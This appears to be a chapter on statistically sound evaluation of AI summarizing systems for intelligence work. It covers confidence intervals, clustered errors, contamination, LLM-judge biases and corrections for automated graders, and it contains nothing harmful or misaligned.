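Before the first run, the evaluator records the exact model version, the full prompt, the temperature and the retrieval settings, and keeps a frozen copy of the document store. Otherwise nobody can tell which system produced the results. If the vendor won't keep the model version fixed, the evaluator can at least date the results and rerun part of the test after each update.

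The test should use the same model settings as the analysts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to stop the results from varying. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from one third to one across the questions. At the temperature analysts use, it will average 67% correct. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer and scores 75%, so the test would give an error rate of 25% instead of 33%.

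Running each request several times shows how much of the error comes from chance in generation. It also helps measure the model's consistency, which matters in itself when the model drafts plans. The graders then mark the outputs by the written rules. The arithmetic below assumes their marks are correct, but graders also make mistakes, which need a separate correction.

### The interval around 6 in 200

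With each request run once, the graders found a severe error in 6 of 200 reports, or 3%. Another 200 requests from the same profile might have produced three or ten such reports. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate 95% of the time over many repeated tests.

The formula in most textbooks uses the normal distribution, or bell curve. With $n$ reports, an observed rate $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

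$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. For 6 errors in 200, the formula gives a range of 0.6% to 5.4%. This range is symmetrical around 3%, which is a reason to doubt it, because an error rate has much more room to be above 3% than below it.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, takes the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of from the observed one, and keeps every candidate that the data do not rule out. The result is

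$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval, usually called "exact", uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of errors, instead of the bell curve. For a test that found six errors, the upper end of the interval is the true error rate at which such a test would find six or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which it would find six or more only 2.5% of the time.

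| Result | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 200 | 0.6% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 6.4% | 1.1% to 6.4% |
| 1 of 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |

A staff that issues 500 reports a month should expect about 15 with a severe error, though the data are compatible with anywhere from about 6 to 32.

The normal formula fails when the sample is small or errors are rare, and tests of good systems tend to have both problems. With 200 reports, the formula gives an interval whose lower end is below zero if the graders find one, two or three errors, and an interval from zero to zero if they find none. At a true rate of 1%, about 13% of tests would find no errors, and such tests need their own methods. The formula can also understate the error rate, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety decision. At a true rate of 3%, nearly 6% of tests would produce an interval that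 lies entirely below the true rate, compared with the intended 2.5%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, used simulation to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random and generated 200 artificial tests for each at several sample sizes. With 100 questions, the normal formula's "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. Wilson's interval contained it at close to the stated rate at every sample size. The researchers prefer Wilson's interval to the exact interval, which is wider than necessary.

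Miller recommends the normal formula, but the two papers are mostly about different kinds of test. Miller's examples include benchmarks with thousands of questions, where the choice of formula hardly matters, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal formula there. For 200 reports with six errors, an evaluator should use Wilson or the exact interval. The two have the same upper end here, but the exact interval is easier to defend to an official who wants a guarantee of at least 95%.

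More data narrows the interval slowly. To estimate a 3% error rate to within about one percentage point, the evaluator needs roughly 1,120 reports, or over 200 hours of grading at the hospital pace. Halving the interval again would take four times as many reports.

### The test questions and the questions they stand for

The interval above is for the error rate on all the requests that the profile describes. A buyer might instead want to know how the system does on just these 200 requests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the test. Intelligence staffs nearly always need the generalized figure, because next month's requests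 will be new.

The same estimated error rate can have different intervals, depending on what the 200 requests represent. If they are the only requests that matter, the only uncertainty comes from the model's random sampling, and enough repeated runs will remove it. If they stand for a larger population, uncertainty also comes from which 200 the evaluator happened to draw, and repeated runs can't reduce that.

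Write $\sigma_b^2$ for the variance between requests, meaning how much the chance of failure differs from one request to another, and $\sigma_w^2$ for the variance within requests, meaning how much the result changes when the same request runs again. With $n$ requests and $K$ runs of each, the squared standard errors are

$$\text{fixed test: } \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK} \qquad\qquad \text{all such requests: } \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}$$

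For the 3% example, suppose that half the total variance lies between requests and half within them. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Requests and runs | Fixed test | All such requests |
|---|---|---|
| 200 requests, 1 run each | 0.85 | 1.21 |
| 200 requests, 5 runs each | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| 200 requests, 20 runs each | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 requests, 1 run each | 0.38 | 0.54 |

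Grading one output from each of 1,000 requests gives a much better estimate of the error rate in future use than grading five outputs from each of 200. But a grader who has already read the sources for a request can mark five outputs from it fairly quickly, so repeated runs may take less work than their number suggests. An evaluator who repeats runs must not treat the 1,000 outputs as independent. A safe method is to average the runs for each request and compute the standard error from the 200 averages.

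Repeating each question brings quickly diminishing returns. In Miller's worked example, where the difficulty of questions varies evenly, two runs instead of one cut the variance of the estimate by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fitted a statistical model to five trials per task and obtained estimates that tracked those from 80 trials. Five runs is therefore a reasonable starting point, though nobody seems to have tested it on intelligence summaries.

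Keller and colleagues also propose a way to estimate these quantities together, the generalized linear mixed model. In plain terms, it gives every system an ability and every question a difficulty, and it assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve. In a simple version, if $p_{ij}$ is the chance that system $i$ answers question $j$ correctly, then

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - d_j$$

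where $a_i$ is the ability and $d_j$ the difficulty. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, so the model never predicts a probability below zero or above one. A computer finds the abilities and the spread of difficulties that best fit all the results at once. The word "mixed" refers to the combination of fixed quantities, such as the abilities, with random ones, such as the difficulties. Because each question helps to estimate every system and each system helps to estimate every question, the model gets more out of the same data.

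NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes a test of this approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). For generalized accuracy, the mixed model gave much the same estimates as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula gave intervals that were much too wide, because it treats the fixed questions as a random sample. Some pairs of models could differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. A supplier who advertises a win on a benchmark may be reporting such a difference.

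Splitting the variance can also reveal differences between tasks with similar average scores. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of data and one about whether logical statements are valid. Compared with the logic task, their scores on the table task varied less when the same question was repeated but more from one question to another. If an intelligence system showed the same pattern, staff could hope to identify in advance the requests it was likely to get wrong and send them to an analyst.

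The narrower intervals depend on the mixed model's assumptions. NIST notes that mixed models require more assumptions than simple averaging but also provide some ways to check them. The three benchmarks yield plenty of wrong answers for fitting such a model, but six severe errors in 200 reports are too few. A bell curve of difficulties fitted to those six would mostly reflect the software's defaults, so the exact interval is the better choice for the reports.

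An evaluator comparing two models, or one model before and after an update, should run both on the same requests. Miller recommends analysing the difference in scores request by request. Hard requests are usually hard for both versions, and that shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with separate samples.

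### Claims that share a report

The 200 reports contain 8,000 claims. Suppose 80 of them are wrong, a claim error rate of 1%. Wilson's formula with $n = 8{,}000$ gives an interval of 0.8% to 1.2%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the claims as independent and errors tend to cluster within reports.

The intraclass correlation, which Marcoci and colleagues used to measure agreement between graders, also measures this clustering. Here it is the share of the variation in claim errors that comes from differences between reports. Call it $\rho$. If every report has $m$ claims, then $n$ claims carry as much information as

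$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The denominator is called the design effect. With 40 claims per report and $\rho = 0.1$, it is $1 + 39 \times 0.1 = 4.9$, and the 8,000 claims are worth about 1,630. The interval for the claim error rate widens to about 0.6% to 1.6%, or between 120 and 320 wrong claims a month instead of 160 to 250.

Longer reports would hardly help, because at this level of correlation 200 reports can never provide more information than 2,000 independent claims. Grading 16 randomly chosen claims from each of 500 reports would take the same 8,000 marks but provide as much information as 3,200 independent claims. However, the graders would have to read the sources for 300 more reports, and because they would mark only some of the claims in each report, they could no longer tell which reports are free of errors.

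The intraclass correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and measured values vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 among school mathematics problems made from the same template with different details, and about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software project. If those values applied to the intelligence summaries, the 8,000 claims would be equivalent to about 270 independent claims at 0.74, or about 3,100 at 0.04.

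Qiu also tested the effect of ignoring the clustering. With 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide and contained the true score 51% of the time. Miller found smaller but still serious effects in published benchmarks with several questions about each passage. The correct standard error was three times the naive one on one benchmark, but only a tenth larger on another.

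With 200 reports, an evaluator can estimate $\rho$ from the test results or use a clustered standard error, which most statistical packages offer. Both become unreliable with only a few clusters. In Qiu's programming tests, intervals based on resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects, and never when they came from one, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Qiu proposes taking $\rho$ from earlier tests or a pilot with at least 15 separate sources, and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For ordinary single-attempt scores, the widened intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

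A mixed model can also handle clustered claims, with reports taking the place of questions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of journal papers and used a mixed model for review items grouped by paper. The difference in factual correctness between GPT-5.2 and the best human reviewer was borderline significant when the researchers averaged by paper, but strongly significant in the mixed model. Part of that gain depends on the model's assumptions, so it is wise to publish both results, as they did. Software for such models often gives an intraclass correlation on the log-odds scale. For rare errors, this is usually much larger than the $\rho$ in the formula above, so the evaluator should not substitute it for $\rho$.

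Whole reports can also cluster. Suppose the 200 test reports cover only 20 events, with ten reports on each, and severe errors have an intraclass correlation of 0.3 within events. The design effect is then 3.7, so the 200 reports provide about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the interval around 3% widens to about 0.7% to 11.5%. This may be the more important correction in practice, because intelligence staffs write many reports about the same few events, and an archive of test items will have the same pattern.

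### How a sound interval can mislead

All these intervals account only for random sampling error. If the test measures the wrong thing, a larger sample narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

A developer can unintentionally make the measured error rate too low by choosing a prompt on the test set. Suppose the developer tries 20 prompts on the 200 test requests and keeps the best, and that every prompt has a true severe-error rate of 3%, with independent results. The best prompt will typically show two errors, or 1%. In about 28% of cases it will show one error or none, and its exact 95% interval will lie wholly below 3%. In practice, results on the same requests are correlated, which makes the bias smaller, but the measured rate will still tend to be too low. Choosing prompts on one set of requests and measuring the error rate on a second, previously unused set avoids this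 bias. After a few rounds of fixing failures and retesting, the second set needs replacing.

Contamination, where the model has seen the test items during training, has a similar effect. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. *Validity*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, lists contamination among the main threats to a score's validity. Max Fenkell of the testing company Scale AI told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that models overfit to widely distributed tests, which is why his company keeps the questions in its new chemistry benchmark private.

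Secret reporting should in principle be free of training-data contamination, since developers can't train on documents they have never had. But graders score factuality on closed cases, and newspapers have often reported what happened in those cases. A model trained on the articles may summarize an ambiguous intercept correctly only because the articles gave the outcome, which won't be available for new intercepts. Evaluators can use cases that closed after the model's training data ends, or change the names, dates and quantities in older cases and see whether the error rate rises.

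In July 2026, NIST began the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which deals with contamination by keeping test data hidden from model developers. Organisations submit original datasets with a task to perform on them, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The programme launched with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it over four phases to hundreds of tasks.

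An intelligence agency can't get much from AITE yet. NIST's *AITE FAQ* lists the first tasks as quantum dots, genomics and events in video, with language processing to follow. NIST intends to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government material below the secret level, so an agency that wants to test on real intercepts would have to build its own version. The design is worth copying, especially its separation of the people who hold the test items from the people who tune the system.

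NIST also warns that nobody should expect results on AITE's tasks to carry over to new data and tasks, and this applies to an agency's private test as well. The mix of requests can change while the model stays exactly the same. Suppose war breaks out. Routine shipping falls from 70% of requests to 30%, several reports on one event rise from 25% to 40%, and contradictory sources rise from 5% to 30%. With the error rates measured in peacetime, the share of reports with a severe error becomes

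$$0.30 \times 0.7\% + 0.40 \times 6\% + 0.30 \times 20\% \approx 8.6\%$$

That is 43 reports a month instead of 15, and the rate is well above 6.4%, the top of the original interval. That interval was valid for peacetime requests only. If an evaluator publishes the rate for each type of request as well as the total, a commander can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes. The breakdown also shows where the test had the least data, which matters here because most of the wartime estimate is based on two errors in ten requests.

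The rates within each type may change too. In a war, place names are unfamiliar, reports arrive incomplete, and an adversary has more reason to plant false reports. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to the AI 800-2 draft from researchers at Princeton, points to a growing number of reports from the field that AI agents do worse in deployment than on benchmarks. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, but its findings are preliminary and none of this evidence concerns intelligence work.

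Wartime test items come mainly from exercises and past conflicts. Exercises provide material that no model has seen, but their reports are usually cleaner than those from a real war. Reports from past conflicts are realistically confused, but the better known the conflict, the more likely the model is to have read about it. It makes sense to use both sources and report their error rates separately. If the system does much better on a well-known conflict than on an exercise, the evaluator should suspect contamination before crediting the system with skill.

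## Using automated graders and correcting for their mistakes

Hand scoring gives the most trustworthy error rates, but few staffs could spare over 90 hours a month for it. They would also have to repeat the work whenever the vendor updates the model, and the same experts may not be available again. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark in which experts graded models' answers to executives' decision problems, lists among its limitations that adding newer models gets harder as the organisers lose access to the original graders.

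An automated grader is a program that marks claims in place of a person. It can mark all 20,000 claims in a month cheaply, but it makes mistakes, so the share of claims it flags is not the error rate. An evaluator can measure and correct for those mistakes by having some of the claims marked by hand.

### How automated graders work

An entailment model is a small language model that developers train to decide whether one text follows from another. It takes a source passage and a claim and produces scores for whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Given the port agent's note and the claim that the *Marisol* loaded on 13 May, it should report a contradiction. If the sources are long, the program compares the claim with each passage in turn and typically keeps the best match. The evaluator chooses how high the support score must be for a claim to pass. A stricter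 threshold catches more errors but also flags more claims that are sound.

Entailment models need little enough computation to run on every output, but they handle paraphrase badly. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared a checker built from an entailment model with a full-sized language model. On text that stayed close to its source, the small checker found 92.7% of the errors that people had marked, against 91.5% for the large model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On news summaries, which reword their sources as intelligence summaries do, the small checker did barely better than chance.

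Other graders split the text into claims and look each one up. FActScore, from 2023, used a language model to break biographies into short facts, checked each against Wikipedia, and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE, from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. A language model rewrote each fact so that it made sense on its own, wrote search queries for it, and decided whether the results supported it. An intelligence staff would search its own files instead. Every step can add mistakes. Splitting may drop a qualifier such as "the agent reported", and a failed search makes a sound claim look unsupported.

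The most flexible method is to use a large language model as a judge. The evaluator gives the model a prompt containing instructions, the output and usually the sources, and the model generates a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes this as $\hat y = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the output and $C$ is the context the evaluator supplies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) distinguishes between asking a judge which of two answers is better and asking it to score one answer. Comparing answers can pick up subtler differences, but the evaluator needs scores for single answers to calculate an error rate. Those scores may shift when the judge model changes, so the evaluator should record the judge's version as carefully as that of the system under test.

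To find omissions, the evaluator can use the same tools to check whether the summary supports each required fact on the graders' list.

### How well they agree with people

*Sensitivity* is the share of real errors that a grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct claims that it does not flag. Their average, the balanced accuracy, is 50% for a grader that guesses at random. Balanced accuracy is more informative than ordinary accuracy, because a grader that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on text in which 1% of the claims are wrong.

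Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench*, the standard reference on hard cases, from summaries by ten language models from eight families. They kept mainly summaries on which five popular automated graders disagreed. Eleven people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported passages. The final set had 660 summaries. The best automated grader, GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

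These figures cover only difficult cases, and selecting cases where graders disagreed lowered the scores, since some graders must be wrong whenever they disagree. But GPT-4-Turbo and several other graders played no part in the selection and still scored between 50% and 58%. Human graders working alone sometimes agreed no more than they would by chance, and they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 on a split between acceptable and unwanted only after discussing their disagreements. The source passages were short, mostly under 400 words.

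More recent measurements suggest that the material a judge receives matters more than the choice of judge. Kumar and his co-authors at the company Hosho ran three judges on public benchmarks, changing only the material in the prompt. In one case, a user had asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system answered that its passages did not give an average cost, although one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it received only this answer, but it flagged the error when it also received the passages.

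On a benchmark with a human label for each claim, the three judges had balanced accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Access to the source mattered far more than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. On news articles, adding a correct reference summary alongside the source erased 82% of the precision gained from the source. Giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of its ability to find errors.

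This is a company preprint, and only 32 of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues tested met the standard they had set in advance. The finding about sources is the most believable, since a judge can't detect a conflict with a document that isn't in its prompt. An intelligence staff would therefore need to give the judge access to the same secret files as the system it grades.

### Biases in model judges

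Model judges make random mistakes, which are fairly easy to tolerate, but they also make systematic ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, a preference for answers in a particular position, and bias from the judge's own knowledge. An evaluator can deal with position bias by running each comparison in both orders, but bias from the judge's knowledge is harder to control. A judge that was trained on newspaper coverage of a case may pass a claim because it is true, even though the source documents don't support it.

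A judge may also favour text from its own model family. Related models share training data and style, so a judge tends to favour their familiar phrasing and may misread an ambiguous manifest in the same way they did. Experiments have found this preference in several models, though its size varies. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that heavy reliance on one judge skews results toward that model's language and style. The effect is hard to isolate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a 2026 paper on self-improving agents, used a single model family throughout and acknowledges that it cannot separate that family's faults from those of judges in general.

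A judge model doesn't always favor models from its own family. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Google's Gemma 4 judge an older Gemma model and a Qwen model on biology questions with known answers. The older Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the Qwen model, but Gemma 4's verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. Mistral Large, a judge unrelated to either model, put it 12.7 points behind. Choosing a judge from another family is still a sensible default, but it does not replace measuring how the judge performs on the system being tested.

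### Correcting the flagged rate

Suppose the staff tries out a new summarizing model, and an automated grader flags 8% of its claims. The grader has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. If $\pi$ is the true error rate, the grader correctly flags 70% of the wrong claims, which make up a share $\pi$ of the total, and mistakenly flags 5% of the rest. With $S_e$ for sensitivity and $S_p$ for specificity, the flagged rate $f$ is

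$$f = \pi S_e + (1-\pi)(1-S_p) = \pi(S_e + S_p - 1) + (1 - S_p)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{f + S_p - 1}{S_e + S_p - 1} = \frac{0.08 + 0.95 - 1}{0.70 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.65} \approx 4.6\%$$

Out of every 1,000 claims, about 46 are wrong, and the grader flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 954 correct claims, so most of its flags are false alarms. The raw flag rate overstates the error rate even more when errors are rarer. If only 1% of the claims were wrong, the same grader would still flag nearly 6%.

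Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to model judges and worked out an interval. (They treat "correct" as the positive result, so their sensitivity is the specificity here and vice versa.) The evaluator never knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly, but estimates them from a calibration sample, which is a set of claims that both people and the grader have marked. If the grader alone scores $n$ claims, and the calibration sample has $m_1$ wrong claims and $m_0$ sound ones, the squared standard error of the corrected rate is roughly

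$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{S_p(1-S_p)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{S_e(1-S_e)}{m_1}}{(S_e + S_p - 1)^2}$$

For 8,000 machine-scored claims, treated as independent, the 95% intervals around 4.6% are:

| Calibration sample | Interval for the true error rate |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity known exactly | 3.7% to 5.5% |
| 100 wrong claims and 1,000 sound ones | 2.3% to 6.9% |
| 100 wrong claims and 200 sound ones | 0% to 9.2% |

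Nearly all the extra width comes from uncertainty about the grader's specificity. If the true specificity were 92% instead of 95%, the corrected error rate would be zero, and if it were 97%, the rate would be 7.5%. Running the grader on more claims does not reduce this uncertainty. For a fixed amount of hand scoring, the best mix under the formula in this example is about ten sound claims for each wrong one.

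Finding 100 wrong claims takes the most work, because at an error rate of 4.6% people would have to check about 2,200 random claims. Planting errors is quicker, but planted errors are usually easier to spot, so they make the grader's sensitivity look higher than it is.

### When the correction breaks down

The denominator, $S_e + S_p - 1$, is Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags wrong and sound claims equally often, in which case the flagged rate does not depend on the error rate. $J$ equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1, so the best grader on FaithBench had a $J$ of about 0.15. With that grader and an error rate near 5%, misjudging the specificity by one percentage point would move the corrected rate by about six points. In Kumar and colleagues' test, the judges that had the source had a $J$ of 0.55 to 0.59, which is high enough to be usable, but not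 by a comfortable margin.

The formula can also produce impossible error rates. If the grader flagged only 4% of the claims, the corrected rate would be −1.5%. Chance can cause this when errors are rare, and the evaluator should then report zero with the upper end of the interval. A negative rate can also mean that the grader's specificity has changed since the calibration.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the error rate changes between calibration and use, provided that the grader catches the same share of wrong claims and passes the same share of sound ones. That condition often fails in practice. In the biology test, the Gemma judge had a $J$ of 0.53 on the Qwen model's answers but only 0.18 on the older Gemma model's. When Fiedler applied one shared correction to both, the estimated gap between the models, which was already in the wrong direction, grew from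 11.5 points to 21.8, with an interval that excluded zero. An intelligence staff should therefore calibrate separately for each summarizing model, and preferably for each type of request, because a grader that does well on routine shipping reports may do badly on contradictory sources.

It is also fair to ask whether the grader is worth using at all. Lee and colleagues compared the corrected estimate with simply spending the same hand-scoring effort on a direct estimate. Even with unlimited free machine scoring, a grader whose sensitivity and specificity both equal $q$ gives the tighter estimate only if the true rate lies within

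$$\frac12 \pm \sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4(2q-1)^2}}$$

For an error rate of 3%, $q$ has to be about 97%, and for 1% it has to be about 99%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough for the correction to beat hand scoring, though one was good enough on an easier benchmark. The grader in the 4.6% example isn't good enough either. Marking 1,100 random claims by hand, without the grader, would give an interval of 3.4% to 5.9%, which is narrower than the 2.3% to 6.9% in the table.

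### Combining hand and machine scores

The correction does so poorly there because it uses the hand-scored claims only to learn about the grader. If they are a random sample, they are also direct evidence about the error rate. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses both kinds of information. The grader marks everything, and people mark a random subset of $n$ claims. With $g$ for the grader's mark, $y$ for the human mark (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) and $N$ for the number of claims that only the grader marked, the estimate is

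$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{machine only}} g \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{hand-scored}} (g - y)$$

The first term is the raw flagged rate, and the second is the grader's average overcount. Suppose people check 1,100 of a month's 20,000 claims and find 51 errors (4.6%), while the grader flags 88 of the same claims (8%), an overcount of 3.4 percentage points. If the grader also flags 8% of the remaining 18,900 claims, the estimated error rate is 8% − 3.4% = 4.6%.

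The subtraction removes the grader's bias no matter how bad the grader is, but the interval narrows only if the grader and the human scorers usually agree. In this example, it widens from ±1.2 points with hand scoring alone to ±1.5, because the grader's false alarms add noise. Later versions of the method multiply the grader's marks by a weight that the evaluator estimates from the data, so a poor grader has little effect on the estimate. The best weight here is about 0.37, which narrows the interval to ±1.1.

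When the machine-scored set is much the larger one, the share of hand scoring that the weighted method saves is roughly the squared correlation between human and machine scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive this for comparisons between two systems, and the same arithmetic applies to one system's error rate. For a grader with 70% sensitivity, the savings would be:

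| True error rate | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 4.6% | 25% | 52% |
| 20% | 46% | 60% |

So the method saves real labour when errors are common or false alarms are rare. It would help much more with contradictory sources, where 20% of reports in the earlier test had severe errors, than with routine ones.

Gao and colleagues tested the approach on six machine-translation datasets. Intervals based only on one model judge's scores contained the true difference between systems about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that combined the judge's scores with hand scores came close to 95% and were narrower than those from hand scoring alone. With few hand-scored items, though, the standard significance test could give too many false positives, so the exact interval remains safer for rare severe errors.

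The hand-scored claims also have to come from the same batch as the rest. Using claims from last year's archive would bias the result if their error rate was different. Hand scoring only the claims that the grader flagged would also bias it, because that would never reveal the errors the grader missed.

Anyone who publishes a machine-graded error rate should give readers enough information to redo the correction. Fiedler recommends reporting whether the figure is raw or corrected, how large the calibration sample was, whether it came from the same model, the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and intervals for all these estimates. It also matters who supplied the "true" marks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, people labeled 15 of the 54 code-quality test items and a model labeled the other 39, which the paper lists as a weakness. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models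 should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue from work on medical and political questions that a hallucination measure lacks validity unless subject experts help build the reference answers from the start. For intelligence summaries, those experts would be working analysts.

### HemingwAI, a defence example

*HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) describes a product that applies these methods for US defence users. Adams and Banerjee work for ASRC Federal, the contractor that built the tool, and presented it with colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition research symposium. HemingwAI breaks a model's answer into claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It retrieves reference passages for each claim and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, with a link to the reference page. A small language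 model then rates the whole answer for relevance, completeness and subjectivity. The tool can run on networks with no outside connection, which classified work often requires.

The developers tested it on HaluBench, a public set of about 15,000 question-answer pairs labeled for hallucination. They report that it detected hallucinations 11% to 21% more accurately than Llama 3.2 did when prompted to judge the answers directly. Each run used only 100 items, so an accuracy of around 75% has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. Llama 3.2 is also a weak baseline for 2026.

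The second test used Army doctrine manuals, and the company's own military specialists asked the questions and judged the results. In one demonstration, the language model expanded "PIR" as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI flagged the mistake and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements". The specialists valued the page links, which seems right because a link lets an analyst check a claim quickly even if the grader is wrong. Adams and Banerjee conclude that the tool can reduce analysts' review work, but they report no measurements of time saved.

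In another answer, HemingwAI verified 18 of 22 claims and displayed a "Confidence Score" of 81.8%. This is the share of claims that passed an automated check, not the probability that the answer is right. An answer whose claims all pass gets 100%, even though a grader with 70% sensitivity would miss 30% of errors. The published results don't include separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, so a user can't correct the score. To correct it, a buyer would need several hundred claims from its own documents, marked by people who don't work for the vendor.

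## Testing summaries

An evaluator who tests a summarizing system on real files never has a complete list of what the files contain. Graders have to read every page to find out what a summary left out, and they will miss things too. An evaluator who writes the source documents avoids this problem, because the list of facts exists before the model runs.

### Building sources with known contents

The evaluator starts with a sheet of facts, then writes a bundle of documents that contain them and a request an analyst might make. The sheet records which documents contain each fact and whether the summary must include it. A bundle on the *Marisol* might have eight short documents, including the port agent's note, a harbour log and a few intercepts. The evaluator then adds difficulties and writes down the correct response to each.

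| Difficulty | What the bundle contains | What a correct summary does |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The agent gives 3 May as the loading date, and the harbour log gives 5 May | Gives both dates with their sources |
| Similar names | A second ship, the *Marisol II*, loaded pesticide the same week | Keeps the two cargoes apart |
| Missing information | The request asks who owns the ship, but no document names an owner | Reports that the owner is unknown |
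| Unreliable source | An anonymous post claims that the ship carries missiles | Attributes the claim to the post or leaves it out |
| Required point | Inspectors did not open two containers | Mentions the containers |

A short summary can avoid most of these traps by leaving the subject out. For example, it can't get the loading date wrong if it never mentions one. The evaluator should therefore tie each trap to a point the summary must include, so that leaving the subject out is scored as an omission. The missiles claim needs no such point, because a good summary may ignore it.

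It also helps to write each bundle in two versions, one with the difficulty and one without, and to run both several times. If the summaries list pesticide in the *Marisol*'s cargo only when the bundle includes the *Marisol II*, the similar name almost certainly caused the error.

Real failures are a good source of traps. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026 and published the results as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish report on the test, describes several confusions between similar dates. When the researchers asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The women's team won the European Championship in both years. Asked how many migrants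 reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to 1 August (14,526), subtracted July's arrivals (2,316) and answered 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the answer still included the arrivals on 1 August. An evaluator could build the same trap from a count of trucks crossing a border.

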